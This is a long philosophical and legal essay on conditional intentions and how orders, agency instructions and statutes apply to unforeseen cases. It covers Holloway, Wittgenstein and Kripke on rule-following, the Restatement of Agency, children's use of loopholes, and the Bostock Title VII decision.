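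Another difficulty is that almost every intention has conditions. Klass intends to go to a faculty meeting, for example, but not if it has been cancelled. He distinguishes background conditions, which a person takes for granted while planning, from foreground conditions, which she treats as open questions. Someone who will buy the building next door only if she gets a loan has a foreground condition, and may sensibly plan for not buying it. A thief who wonders what is in the holdall also has a foreground condition. Klass thinks the distinction matters a great deal to someone relying on a promise, because she needs to know what the other person regards as undecided, but the owner of the holdall is not relying on the thief for anything. Klass reports that Gideon Yaffe, who applies the same theory of planning to criminal law, does not make criminal liability depend on whether a condition is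 foreground or background.

### The carjacker who hoped not to shoot

Yaffe (2004), in *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea*, points out that a defendant's exact intention can make a difference of years in prison, and sometimes of life or death. One of his examples is the US federal carjacking law, which applies only if the offender intends to cause death or serious bodily harm. François Holloway and an armed accomplice followed drivers until they parked, then demanded their keys at gunpoint. According to the government's brief in the US Department of Justice's *Holloway v. US*, the accomplice testified that they planned to take the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him "a hard time". Holloway punched one driver who hesitated, but there was no other violence.

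In 1999 the Supreme Court upheld his convictions by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens wrote that the defendant needed only to have intended, when taking the car, to harm the driver "if necessary to steal the car" (as quoted by the Federalist Society). An empty threat would not have been enough. The majority thought Congress could hardly have meant to exclude the ordinary carjacking, in which the driver hands over the keys.

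PastPaperHero's *Holloway v. United States, 526 U.S. 1 (1999)* summarises Justice Scalia's dissent. He argued that people do not normally say they intend something if it depends on a condition they hope will never come true. A woman who would sell her house if she lost her job does not "intend to sell her house". Justice Thomas dissented separately because he did not think the law had treated conditional intent as intent consistently enough for Congress to have relied on it.

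Ferrero's account offers a reply to Scalia. Masetto, another character in *Don Giovanni*, plans to beat Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. Masetto would much prefer that Giovanni never tried, but he has to be ready to beat him until the danger has passed. Holloway's accomplice was ready too, since he had the gun in his hand. Scalia is probably right that "he intends to shoot the driver" would be a misleading report of the accomplice's plan, but the accomplice may still have formed an intention about shooting. On the separate question of whether the statute covers such a plan, the majority's argument about the typical carjacking is stronger than either side's argument about English usage.

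Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, a conditional purpose counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Someone who takes an umbrella from a stand, meaning to keep it only if it proves to be his own, is not planning a theft. A thief who means to take the contents of a handbag only if they are valuable still has the purpose of stealing, because that condition does not protect the owner from loss.

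A conditional intention is harder to prove when its condition never comes true. The jury in *Holloway* had the accomplice's testimony, but juries often have no such witness. A Cambridge Law Journal note, *Speculative leap in inferring conditional intent* (2023), discusses an English murder prosecution over an attack planned on a man called Leon. The trial judge found no evidence that the defendant had meant to help attack anyone else. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that a jury could infer an intention to help attack "anyone who got in the way". As the note's title suggests, we can easily credit people with plans for situations they may never have considered.

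### Before the bag is opened

A thief who has not yet looked inside the bag is committed to searching it and to being ready to take what he wants. He is also committed, for each thing in it, to taking that thing if it passes his test. Whether a thing can pass before he looks depends on the test. If the men at the van had decided to take anything they could sell for £20, the diving equipment had passed before they touched the door. If they meant to look inside and see what they wanted, nothing in the holdall had yet passed or failed. In that case they certainly intended to steal, but it would be wrong to say that they intended to steal the diving equipment.

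Jephthah's vow fixed the test, and whoever opened the door would meet it whether Jephthah liked it or not. A thief applies his own test of what is worth taking and can drop the plan at any moment. Until he does, he is answerable for intending to take other people's property, even though he has not decided which property to take.

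## "Show the children a game": what an order excludes without anyone having thought of it

Someone who gives an order, unlike a thief choosing what to steal, leaves another person to judge what fits the description, and that person may judge in a way the speaker never imagined. In a remark beside section 70 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines one person telling another, "Shew the children a game." The second person teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first says, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the exclusion of the dice game must have come before the speaker's mind when he gave the order.

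Suppose a father tells a babysitter, "Show the children a game," and comes home to find them betting their pocket money on dice. He can truthfully say that he didn't mean that, and nobody will suppose that he had thought of dice and ruled them out. But it is hard to say what makes his remark true. Gambling with dice is a game, and he mentioned no exceptions and had none in mind. Perhaps he has only now decided against dice and is pretending that he excluded them all along.

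He can't be objecting to dice as such, since snakes and ladders uses a die. "That sort of game" may mean games played for money, games of chance, or games adults play in bars, and he may not have settled on any of these even as he complains.

### Adding two past a thousand

Wittgenstein discusses an arithmetical order at more length. A teacher has taught a pupil to write out series of numbers on command. At "+1" the pupil writes the natural numbers, and at "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. All their exercises and tests have stopped at 1000. The teacher now tells him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

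When the teacher objects, the pupil doesn't understand. He thought this was what the teacher wanted, and says he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they all fit what he has done. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, then 6 up to 3000. He is like someone who looks from the fingertip back towards the wrist when another person points.

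The teacher will say that he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. Did he also mean him to write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034? There are infinitely many such steps, and he can't have thought of them all. He may answer that he meant one thing, that the pupil should always write the next number but one, and that all the steps follow from this. But the pupil could accept that sentence too and apply it in his own way, since they disagree about what follows from it after 1000.

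The teacher's protest can be taken as either of two claims:

The teacher meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000.

The teacher thought of the step from 1000 to 1002.

Wittgenstein accepts that the teacher meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, but denies that the teacher must have thought of that step. He even lets the teacher say that he already knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 should come next. The mistake is to imagine that the teacher had already taken every step in his mind. "I already knew" means something like "If someone had asked me then, I would have said 1002." Wittgenstein compares this to saying that one would have jumped in to save somebody if he had fallen into the water. A person can be sure of that without having thought about it beforehand. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, quotes a later remark that it is correct to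 say "I meant you to do this" about a case one never considered, because "to mean it" did not mean "to think of it".

So the father doesn't need to have thought about dice either. But his case differs from the teacher's, because a dice game fits the word "game", whereas writing 1004 does not fit the words "add 2" as nearly everyone understands them. An explanation of how a general order applies to new cases might therefore account for the teacher's order, which covers a step he never considered, but not for the father's, which excludes something its words seem to include.

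### Kripke's sceptic

In a book of 1982, Saul Kripke drew from these passages an argument that nobody ever means anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out in detail. Suppose that I have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks me for 68 + 57. I answer 125. A "bizarre" sceptic then suggests that in the past I used the plus sign for a different function, which he calls quaddition. Writing it as ⊕:

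x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

All the sums I have ever done fit quaddition as well as they fit addition. If I meant quaddition, and I want to keep using the sign as I always have, I should answer 5. The sceptic accepts arithmetic and lets me recall, accurately, everything I have ever done or thought. He asks which of these facts about me makes it true that I meant addition.

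My past answers don't settle whether I meant addition or the other function, since they fit both. Any general instruction I gave myself for adding consisted of more words, which the sceptic can reinterpret too. A feeling or a mental picture contains nothing about 68 and 57. My disposition to give the sum doesn't settle it either, because some numbers are too long for me to take in. I have no disposition to add those, so a function that differs from addition only for them would fit my dispositions just as well. What I am disposed to say also includes my mistakes. Kripke objects that a disposition settles what I will answer, when the question was what I ought to answer.

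The sceptic concludes that there was no fact about what I meant. Tomorrow he can say the same about today, so there is no such fact now either. Kripke calls the idea that all language is meaningless "insane and intolerable", and offers a "sceptical solution" on Wittgenstein's behalf. On this solution, no fact about the speaker makes it true that he means addition, but we can still talk about meaning, and our use of such talk depends on the conditions under which a community accepts it. On the sceptic's argument alone, the father meant neither to exclude dice nor to include hopscotch, and he gave the babysitter no order.

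Wright replies that Kripke's sceptic unfairly demands that I infer what I meant from facts of some other kind, without showing that knowledge of meaning has to come by inference. The same demand would let a sceptic deny many other facts. Suppose I say that I saw it raining yesterday, and a sceptic allows me to cite only what I now seem to remember, the damp ground and the weather records. He could explain all of these away and conclude that there was no fact about what I saw. I should answer that I remember seeing the rain. In the same way, I can answer Kripke's sceptic that I remember what I intended.

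For this to work, an intention must be something that a person knows without inference and that applies to endless cases. Kripke thought it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could do this. Wright answers that our everyday idea of intention already has both features. People do not normally discover what they intend by examining their recent thoughts. And a landowner may intend to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land:

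The landowner intends that ∀x (if x trespasses, he prosecutes x)

If someone intends to prosecute every trespasser, it follows that he must prosecute each particular trespasser to carry out his intention. This is no stranger than any other general statement having endless consequences. Wright admits that the everyday idea of intention might turn out to be incoherent, and claims only that the sceptic's argument does nothing to show that it is.

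That seems right, and it gives the teacher what he needs, but the father needs more. Suppose a girl runs across the landowner's field to escape a dog. She is trespassing, so by the formula the landowner is to prosecute her, and he might well say that he never meant people like her. He can know his own intention without inference and still have to think about whether it includes the girl.

David Lewis gave a shorter answer to Kripke, which he called naive and defended as correct. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. Nothing in the person calculating amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases, so that person intends addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the objection that Lewis makes it a mystery how people know what they mean, since they don't find out by comparing how natural the candidate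 meanings are. His answer also seems to favour the babysitter, because "any game" is more uniform than "any game except the kind people play for money", and nothing in the father's mind made the exception.

### The words of the order

Philosophers and lawyers have looked for what limits the father's order in its words, in what he would have said if asked, in his purpose, and in the shared practices that surround an order. On any of these accounts, we have to explain why the order excludes gambling with dice. The case is harder if the babysitter teaches the children poker and they play for dried beans. Nobody loses money and the younger child practices counting, but poker is a gambling game, and the children may well want to try it later with coins.

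If an order covers whatever its words conventionally cover, the babysitter obeyed in both cases. The father may have wanted something narrower, but then he should have said so. This view is a little harsh, but it has the advantage that a hearer, who can't see into the speaker's mind, can hold him to what he said.

The words of an order often don't settle what it covers. Wittgenstein chose the word "game" with care, because he can find no single feature common to board games, card games, ball games, patience and ring-a-ring-a-roses, though they resemble one another in various ways. Nobody has drawn a boundary around what counts as a game. Someone could draw one for a special purpose, but the father could not recognise it as the boundary he had always had in mind, because he never had one. The same problem arises in legal language. *Finding Wittgenstein*, a law review article, discusses the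 legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park, and finds that the words don't settle whether the ban includes bicycles.

People who know English agree that gambling with dice is clearly a game, and they agree just as readily that the father didn't ask for it. So the limit on his order can't come from the meaning of the word "game".

### What he would have said

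Wittgenstein's gloss on "I already knew" suggests another account, on which an order excludes whatever the speaker would have excluded if asked. If the babysitter had asked, "Shall I teach them to gamble with dice?", the father would have said "Certainly not", so his order excludes gambling with dice even though he never thought of it.

This gives the right answer about dice but excludes too much elsewhere. If the babysitter had asked about chess, he might have said, "Not chess, they'll only squabble." But if she teaches them chess without asking, she has done what he told her to do. The woman at the dinner would have spared the wedding gift if she had known about it, but her order still covered that bottle. People's answers to imaginary questions mix what they would have preferred with what they ordered. The answers can also be wrong. A tired teacher might say that 100038 comes after 100034,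 but that would not make it what he had meant.

A further problem in the poker case is that the father's answer depends on how she describes the game. If she asks, "May I teach them poker?", he says no. If she asks, "May I teach them a card game with beans, to help with their sums?", he says that it sounds lovely. Both questions are about the same game, but he approves of it under only one description, so there is no single answer he would have given.

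If we imagine telling him everything about the game before he answers, he would be thinking harder about children and cards than he ever had, and his answer might be a decision he makes on the spot. Wittgenstein remarks of the "+2" series that it would almost be more correct to say that every step needs a new decision than that it needs a new intuition. This seems exaggerated for the step from 1000 to 1002, but it describes the father's answer about poker quite well. When an order has many authors, as a statute does, it is also unclear whom we should imagine asking.

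### What the order was for

A third account limits an order by its purpose. Its best-known illustration comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who published the judgments of an imaginary court in 1949. One of the judges argues that courts should read statutes in the light of their purpose. He says that even the stupidest housemaid knows that when her master tells her to "drop everything and come running", he has overlooked the possibility that she is rescuing the baby from the rain barrel.

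The maid should obviously hold on to the baby, but she can't infer this from the purpose of the order. Suppose her master is calling because the kitchen is on fire. Letting go of the baby would get her there sooner and free both her hands to help. She holds on because he cares more about the baby than about the kitchen, and his concern for the baby isn't why he called her.

The dice raise the same difficulty. If the father wanted the children occupied until supper, gambling will do that. To exclude dice, we have to attribute some wider purpose to him, such as the children's good. But if that wider purpose fixes what he ordered, a babysitter who thinks music is better for children than games could make them practise the violin and claim to have carried out his order. Sidgwick warned that a promiser does not normally undertake to fulfil the other party's further aims, and the same applies to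 someone who takes an order.

The poker game serves the narrow purpose, since the children are happily occupied. Under the wider purpose, the father and the babysitter could reasonably argue about whether poker is good for children, but he gave no order about that.

An order's purpose is more useful for adding to the order than for limiting it. If the game needs a pencil and paper, the babysitter may fetch them from the desk without asking the father.

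### What everyone takes for granted

The philosopher John Searle pointed out that we understand "cut the grass" and "cut the cake" differently, although "cut" seems to have the same literal meaning in both. Someone who cuts the lawn with a cake knife, or runs a mower over the cake, has not done as he was told. We understand this from what we know about lawns and cakes and what people do with them, which Searle called the Background, and not from the definition of "cut". The Background can change with the setting. On a farm that sells strips of turf, slicing the grass with a blade might be what the order requires.

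On this account, the father relied on what people who look after children generally know about the games adults teach them. He no more needed to exclude gambling than to exclude a game with the kitchen knives, and he could not have listed everything he was taking for granted. Wittgenstein observes that any interpretation of a rule "hangs in the air along with what it interprets", so a longer order would only have given the babysitter more words to apply. A signpost guides people because there is a custom of using signposts, and Wittgenstein thinks that giving and obeying orders also depends on custom, so there could not have been just one order in the history of the world.

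Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, suggests how the babysitter could rule out dice for money without following a longer, unspoken rule about children's games. Ginsborg stresses that the boy who writes 1004 is still a pupil. Children learn to continue patterns before they grasp the rules for them, and a child can see that 1002 fits what came before without having any rule in mind. A baby can learn to clap whenever an adult claps, long before she has the concept of clapping. If Ginsborg is right, a babysitter who has spent enough time around parents and children could see that dice for money don't belong, even if she couldn't define the games that do.

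In *What Have I Done?*, Chappell (2013) argues that our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing something determines the content of an intentional action, and that a person can't change this with a little speech in his own head. In one example, a man tells himself every evening that he will just put his head round the door of the bar and ask whether Jeff has been in, but for 25 years he has stayed until closing time. Anyone can see that he intends to have a drink. If orders work the same way, the babysitter can't make gambling part of the father's order by telling herself that it is, after all, a game. Likewise, if the father had silently ruled out hopscotch, she would not have disobeyed him by teaching it.

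This account best explains the dice and the baby in the rain barrel. It shows why the speaker did not have to think of the exception and why the hearer should have known about it. Its weakness is that people's practices differ. Wittgenstein himself imagines two people who react differently to the same order and training, and asks, "Which one is right?" A babysitter whose grandmother taught every six-year-old in the family to play poker for beans may be working for a family that keeps no cards in the house. Common practice can also be a bad guide to what a particular speaker means. If the father is a croupier who has often told the babysitter that he wants his children to learn craps, she would be obtuse to think he couldn't have meant dice.

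So shared practice gives no clear answer about the poker, and perhaps there isn't one. Nothing the father said, wanted or took for granted had settled the matter. When he comes home and says, "I didn't mean that sort of game", he is entitled to forbid it in future, but it is much less clear that he can accuse her of going against his order.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

Courts have to decide such cases when someone has spent another person's money or signed a contract in that person's name. In American law, the standard statement of the rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). It defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes this definition and examines how far the rules could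 govern software that acts for its users.

Under section 2.02, an agent's authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do, expressly or by implication, and acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's instructions and objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent must read the instructions as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the loyalty an agent owes a principal. DeMott stresses loyalty in her own writing on instructions, since a loyal agent does not search an instruction for the reading that suits the agent best.

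This rule draws on all four accounts. It starts with the words of the instruction, extends them to serve the principal's objectives, and limits them by context and the principal's known wishes. The rule is meant for commercial agents, but it handles the babysitter's cases well. No reasonable babysitter would think she had authority to teach gambling for money, unless she was working for the croupier. The rule would let her fetch the pencil and paper. She could reasonably have thought the poker was allowed, and if she had doubts she could have telephoned.

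The rule also applies at the moment the agent acts. Fuller's master doesn't know where the baby is when he calls out, but the maid does, and her authority depends on how she can reasonably interpret his order while holding the baby. The same applies to the nephew in the wine cellar. If the bottle had no card, he could reasonably take "the oldest bottle" to mean the one he opened. If a card reading "For the happy couple" hung from its neck, he had a reason to go back upstairs and ask, although his aunt's words and state of mind were the same in both cases.

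A reasonable agent can still misunderstand an instruction, and then has authority to do something the principal did not mean. The principal is normally bound by what the agent does. A court that reaches this result is deciding which of the two should bear the loss from an unclear instruction, not what the principal intended. It usually chooses the one who could have made the instruction clearer.

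### Doing what someone said and not what they wanted

So far the babysitter has been trying to do as the father asked. She might instead know that he wouldn't want dice, teach the children to play anyway, and say, "But you told me to show them a game." Psychologists call this using a loophole. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, 2021) defines it as exploiting an ambiguity in a request to follow the speaker's words while frustrating the speaker's wishes. According to a later paper, also called *Loopholes*, its senior author told a child, "It's time to put the tablet down." The child put the tablet down on the table and went on watching the film.

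The researchers also call loopholes "intentional misunderstandings", though strictly the child understood the request and was only pretending not to. To pretend convincingly, a child has to know both what the speaker wants and what else the words could cover. Loopholes are therefore useful evidence about whether hearers grasp unstated limits.

Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) began this line of research with *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*. The early work combined a survey of parents with an experiment on how people judge loopholes. Adults thought that using a loophole would have milder consequences for a person than refusing outright, and children increasingly drew the same distinction between the ages of four and ten.

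*Learning Loopholes* reports four studies with 733 participants in the United States. In the first, parents (260 of them, according to the website The Doctor Will See You Now) described how their children, aged 3 to 18, used loopholes. The parents reported that this began at around age five or six. In the second study, children aged four to ten judged how much trouble a child in a story would get into. According to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'*, four-year-olds expected the same trouble for using a loophole as for ignoring the parent, while children from five to eight expected less trouble for the loophole. In the third, children aged five to ten predicted what other children would do, and they expected more loopholes when the child and the parent wanted different things. In the fourth, the researchers gave 140 children aged five to nine a situation and asked them to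 invent a loophole for it. Older children were better at this.

Parents' memories are only a rough guide to when a habit began, but the children's own judgements change at about the same age. The five-year-olds who expected the loophole to bring less trouble also understood what the parent in the story was asking for. They understood it without a list of exceptions, as the father would have hoped an adult babysitter would.

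The reason loopholes bring less trouble is less obvious. One possibility is that the words of an order have some authority of their own, so a child who stays within them has partly obeyed. Another is that parents can't be sure the child didn't genuinely misunderstand. The second reason would give the babysitter little protection, since few people would believe she thought the father wanted his children to gamble. She may also lose sympathy because of what she taught them. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, studied loopholes that frustrate the speaker and also break a moral rule, and found that the violation makes the loophole worse.

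## Title VII and Bostock: a law applied to cases its authors did not expect

A babysitter who is unsure what the father meant can call him, but employers and judges can't do this with a statute. Hundreds of legislators voted for it, often for different reasons, and it may outlast them all. American courts faced this difficulty with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to refuse to hire, to dismiss or otherwise to "discriminate against any individual" because of that person's race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

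In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether an employer violates Title VII by firing someone for being gay or transgender. Clayton County had fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, soon after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company had fired an instructor, Donald Zarda, days after he mentioned that he was gay. A funeral home had hired Aimee Stephens when she presented as a man, and fired her when she wrote that she would be living and working as a woman. The Court ruled 6–3 that the law forbids such firings, although few people in 1964 would have expected it to.

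### Changing one thing at a time

Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the majority opinion, assumed, as the employers argued, that "sex" means the biological distinction between male and female. His argument depends on the words "because of", which courts take to require a *but-for cause*, something without which the result would not have happened. To test whether a factor is one, we change it, leave everything else alone and see whether the outcome changes. An event can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, each may be a but-for cause of the collision. An employer therefore breaks the law if the employee's sex was one but-for cause of the firing, even if something else mattered more.

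Gorsuch then imagines two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men. The employer sees no difference between them except their sex. Suppose the employer fires the man for being attracted to men and keeps the woman. The man would have kept his job had he been a woman, so his sex is a but-for cause of his dismissal. The argument about transgender employees has the same form. An employer who fires someone identified as male at birth for living as a woman would have kept an otherwise identical employee identified as female at birth.

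Gorsuch argues that the statute protects individuals, not groups, so an employer who fires a man for being gay cannot defend himself by saying that he would fire a lesbian too and so treats men and women equally. An employer who fires Hannah for not being feminine enough and Bob for not being masculine enough has broken the law twice. In 1978 the Court had ruled against an employer who made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The scheme was fair between the sexes as groups, but an individual woman might pay more and still die as early as a man.

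A better objection is that the comparison changes two things at once. If Bostock had been a woman attracted to men, he would have been heterosexual as well as female. The employers argued that to test the effect of sex alone, we should compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom the county would have fired just as readily. Gorsuch replies with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. This employer could make the same objection when he turns down a woman who wants to be a mechanic. Nobody would accept his argument that comparing her with a male mechanic changes both her sex and her failure to conform to gender roles, and that she should instead be compared with a man who wants to be a secretary, whom he would also turn down.

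The employers seem unable to distinguish the two cases by logic alone. "Attracted to one's own sex" and "seeking the other sex's job" both describe how a person's sex relates to something else. If we change the person's sex, either description stays true only if we also change whom they are attracted to or which job they seek.

### The employer's reason

Justice Alito, in a dissent that Justice Thomas joined, argues that the example of the two employees works only because of how Gorsuch describes the employer's objection. If the employer objects to attraction to men, the man and the woman both have the trait he objects to and differ only in sex. If he objects to attraction to one's own sex, only the man has the trait, so the two employees differ in that as well as in sex. To test which description is right, Alito adds a man and a woman who are both attracted to women. The employer now fires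 the gay man and the lesbian and keeps the other two. The two he fires have only attraction to their own sex in common, so that is presumably why he fires them.

In another of Gorsuch's examples, an employer has a policy of firing anyone he knows to be gay, and a model employee brings a wife, Susan, to the office party. Gorsuch points out that whether the employee keeps the job depends entirely on whether the employee is a man or a woman. Alito replies that the employer already knew the employee was a woman and thought highly of her, and that he fired her because he learned at the party that she was a lesbian.

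An employer could reject gay applicants without knowing their sex, by using a form that leaves it out and has a box for gay applicants to tick. Alito argues that nobody can intentionally discriminate on the basis of something he doesn't know, and the employees' lawyer had conceded at the hearing that this would not be sex discrimination. Gorsuch disagrees, and challenges the reader to write instructions for who should tick the box without using "man", "woman", "sex" or a synonym. The employer has adopted a rule that depends on sex even if he doesn't know the sex of any applicant, much as the thief had chosen a test before he opened the handbag.

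Gorsuch seems right that such a rule depends on sex. But a rule can depend on a characteristic without being directed against anyone who has it. Suppose an employer refuses to hire people who were born in the same month as their spouse, and turns away a man because he and his wife were both born in June. If the man had been born in May, he would have got the job, so his birth month is a but-for cause of his rejection. Yet the employer has no objection to people born in June, and most people would hesitate to say that he discriminates against people because of their birth month.

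Alito has trouble with a similar case. Lower courts have held that firing someone for having a spouse of another race is race discrimination, even if the employer applies the rule to black and white employees alike. Alito accepts this on historical grounds, because bans on interracial relationships helped keep black people in an inferior position, whereas he thinks discrimination against gay people was never part of a project to subjugate men or women. This history may be a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it goes beyond the words "because of such individual's race", and Alito admits that without the history it is not easy to see how the lower courts' decisions fit those words.

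Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented separately, grants for the sake of argument that Bostock's employer literally fired him because of his sex, but objects that courts must follow the ordinary meaning of a law, which can be narrower than its literal meaning. A baby stroller is literally a vehicle, but no good judge would apply a ban on vehicles in the park to one. "Cold war" could literally mean any war fought in winter, but people don't ordinarily use it that way. In ordinary speech, Kavanaugh argues, Bostock and Zarda lost their jobs because they were gay, not because they were men. An employer who has to dismiss two people from a staff of one straight man, one straight woman, one gay man and one lesbian will fire the two women if he is hostile to women, and the gay man and the lesbian if he is hostile to gay people.

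Kavanaugh finds the same usage in the law. Every federal statute that prohibits discrimination because of sexual orientation lists it separately from sex. The first ten federal appeals courts to consider whether Title VII covers sexual orientation all decided that it does not, and none of the thirty judges dissented. A reasonable agent reads an instruction as other reasonable people would, and an employer who asked a lawyer in 2010 whether Title VII protected gay employees would very probably have heard that it did not.

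Gorsuch accepts that the employees would have told their friends they were fired for being gay or transgender. But he observes that people in conversation name the cause that will interest the listener and don't list every but-for cause. In 1971 the Court had ruled against a company that hired fathers of young children but not mothers. A woman the company turned away would probably have told her friends it was because she had small children, though her sex was also a cause. This is a good reply to the argument from what people tell their friends, but it doesn't show that the phrase "discriminate because of sex", taken as a whole, has no narrower ordinary meaning.

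### A kind of treatment or a list of practices

"Congress banned firing people for being gay" is surely false as a de dicto report of what Congress did in 1964. Alito recalls that psychiatrists then classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, that every state except Illinois made sodomy a crime, and that federal agencies could refuse to employ gay people. The word "transgender" did not yet exist. But the majority needs the sentence to be true only as a de re report. With ∀x used as it was for Jephthah's vow, we can distinguish two accounts of the ban:

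Congress ordered that ∀x (if x is a firing because of sex, no employer carries out x)

∀x (if x is a firing because of sex, Congress had x in mind and forbade x)

On the first account, Congress banned a kind of treatment, and the ban covers whatever turns out to be of that kind. On the second, it banned only the practices it had thought of. The second account is false of nearly every general law. Gorsuch writes that the limits of the drafters' imagination "supply no reason to ignore the law's demands". He lists practices that now seem plainly unlawful but officials once thought Title VII allowed. In 1965 the agency that enforces Title VII advised that listing men's and women's jobs separately in advertisements was merely helpful. Some judges held that an employer could fire a woman for refusing his sexual advances.

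It would also be hard to decide whose expectations should count. By 1969, one employee had brought a Title VII claim for anti-gay discrimination, so somebody had thought of the idea within a few years of the law's passage. Howard Smith, the congressman who proposed adding "sex" to the bill, may have hoped the addition would defeat it, though historians dispute this. If so, his expectations would be a strange guide to what the law covers.

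The dissenters accept that Title VII can ban things Congress did not foresee. Kavanaugh agrees that it protects men and forbids sexual harassment, whether or not anyone who voted for it expected this. He denies that firing a man for being gay is "a firing because of sex". The distinction between de re and de dicto reports can't settle this dispute, because a de re report may use a new description only if it fits the same thing. The distinction does show that if the firing fits the words of the ban, it doesn't matter that Congress failed to foresee it.

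The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished what lawmakers meant to say from what they expected to follow from it. In his comment on Antonin Scalia's book *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997), he imagines a boss who tells his manager to hire the most qualified applicant. The boss is confident that his own son is the most qualified, and might not have given the instruction otherwise. But if the manager thinks someone else is better qualified, and hires the son only to keep his own job, the manager has not done what the boss told him to do.

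Dworkin's main example was the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans "cruel and unusual punishments". The people who adopted it in 1791 expected executions to continue. If they meant to ban only the punishments they considered cruel, the amendment allows the death penalty. But if they meant to ban whatever punishments are in fact cruel and unusual, and the death penalty is one, they banned it without knowing it.

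Scalia, then a Supreme Court justice, agreed that judges should go by what lawmakers said and not by what they expected. But he thought that "cruel" in the amendment referred to the moral views of 1791. He argued that if it meant whatever each generation considers cruel, it would protect nobody from a more brutal future generation. He also pointed out that the Constitution itself mentions capital crimes. His argument about brutal generations doesn't quite rebut Dworkin's, because a brutal generation could be wrong about what is cruel. It is a better argument about judges, who can apply such a standard only by relying on their own opinions of what is cruel.

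Scalia's reply does not help the employers in *Bostock* much, because "sex" is not a moral word and the majority had accepted the employers' definition of it. In 1998 Scalia wrote the Court's unanimous opinion in *Oncale*, which held that Title VII can protect a man from sexual harassment by other men. He acknowledged that such harassment was not the main evil Congress had been concerned with. A commentary from Stanford Law School calls *Oncale* Scalia's "Bostock-like moment". Alito thinks comparing the two cases is unfair, because anyone reading a ban on sex discrimination would see that it protects both sexes.

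In a later book with Bryan Garner, Scalia went further and denied that legislatures have any intention except to enact the text. Goldsworthy (2021), in *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism*, argues that this denial, applied strictly, would make their own method unworkable. Judges who follow that method use context and purpose to correct drafting mistakes and to identify background assumptions that qualify the literal words. Without such assumptions, it would be hard to explain why a ban on vehicles does not cover the stroller.

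### Asking ordinary readers

Both sides in *Bostock* claimed to follow what the words meant to the public in 1964. Alito writes that if every living American had been surveyed that year, hardly any would have thought sex discrimination included discrimination because of sexual orientation. That survey is no longer possible, but researchers have looked for other evidence of what the public understood.

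Alito cites a study by James Phillips, who searched a large database of documents from the period for phrases of the form "discriminate against someone because of" a trait. Phillips found that writers used them for treatment that came from prejudice or biased ideas about people with that trait. An employer can dislike gay people without having such ideas about men or women, so the finding supports the dissenters. But it shows how people usually used the phrase, not everything the phrase could cover. The employer with the pension scheme relied on accurate statistics and had no hostility to women, yet Alito agrees that the scheme was plainly sex discrimination.

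The legal scholar James Macleod tested the other half of the phrase in *Ordinary Causation* (2019). Courts had justified the but-for test as the ordinary meaning of expressions such as "because of" and "results from". In survey experiments, Macleod found that ordinary people do not follow that test when they use causal language. This weakens the majority's claim to apply plain English, though Gorsuch could reply that the but-for test was already settled law.

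For a larger study, *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022), Kevin Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse asked 4,500 people in the United States and a group of law students to apply rules to imaginary situations. People tended to read the rules less literally than the words allow. They often took a general word such as "any" to have unstated limits, as the babysitter should have done with "a game". This favours Kavanaugh's general warning against literal readings. It does not show whether people would place this particular limit on "because of sex", and readers in 2022 may well differ from readers in 1964.

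### "Impersonate", "intend" and "regard"

Lawyers often present cases like *Bostock* as a conflict between the literal words of a law and its purpose. Anderson argues that many other conflicts of this kind are illusory, because lawyers miss the literal reading that suits the purpose, as in the case of Easom's handbag. This happens with verbs that linguists call opaque, such as "intend", "impersonate", "endeavor" and "regard". In conversation we choose between the two readings without noticing. Anderson suggests that we do worse when we stop to analyse a sentence, as lawyers have to, and that legal practice tends to spread the mistake from one case to the next.

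One of her examples is a man who voted in the name of his dead neighbour. In *Whiteley v Chappell* (1868), English prosecutors charged him under a law against impersonating "any person entitled to vote". The court acquitted him, reluctantly, because a dead man is not entitled to vote. If we take impersonating someone to mean pretending to be that person, the charge has two readings:

∃x (x is entitled to vote and he pretends that he is x)

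He pretends that ∃x (x is entitled to vote and he is x)

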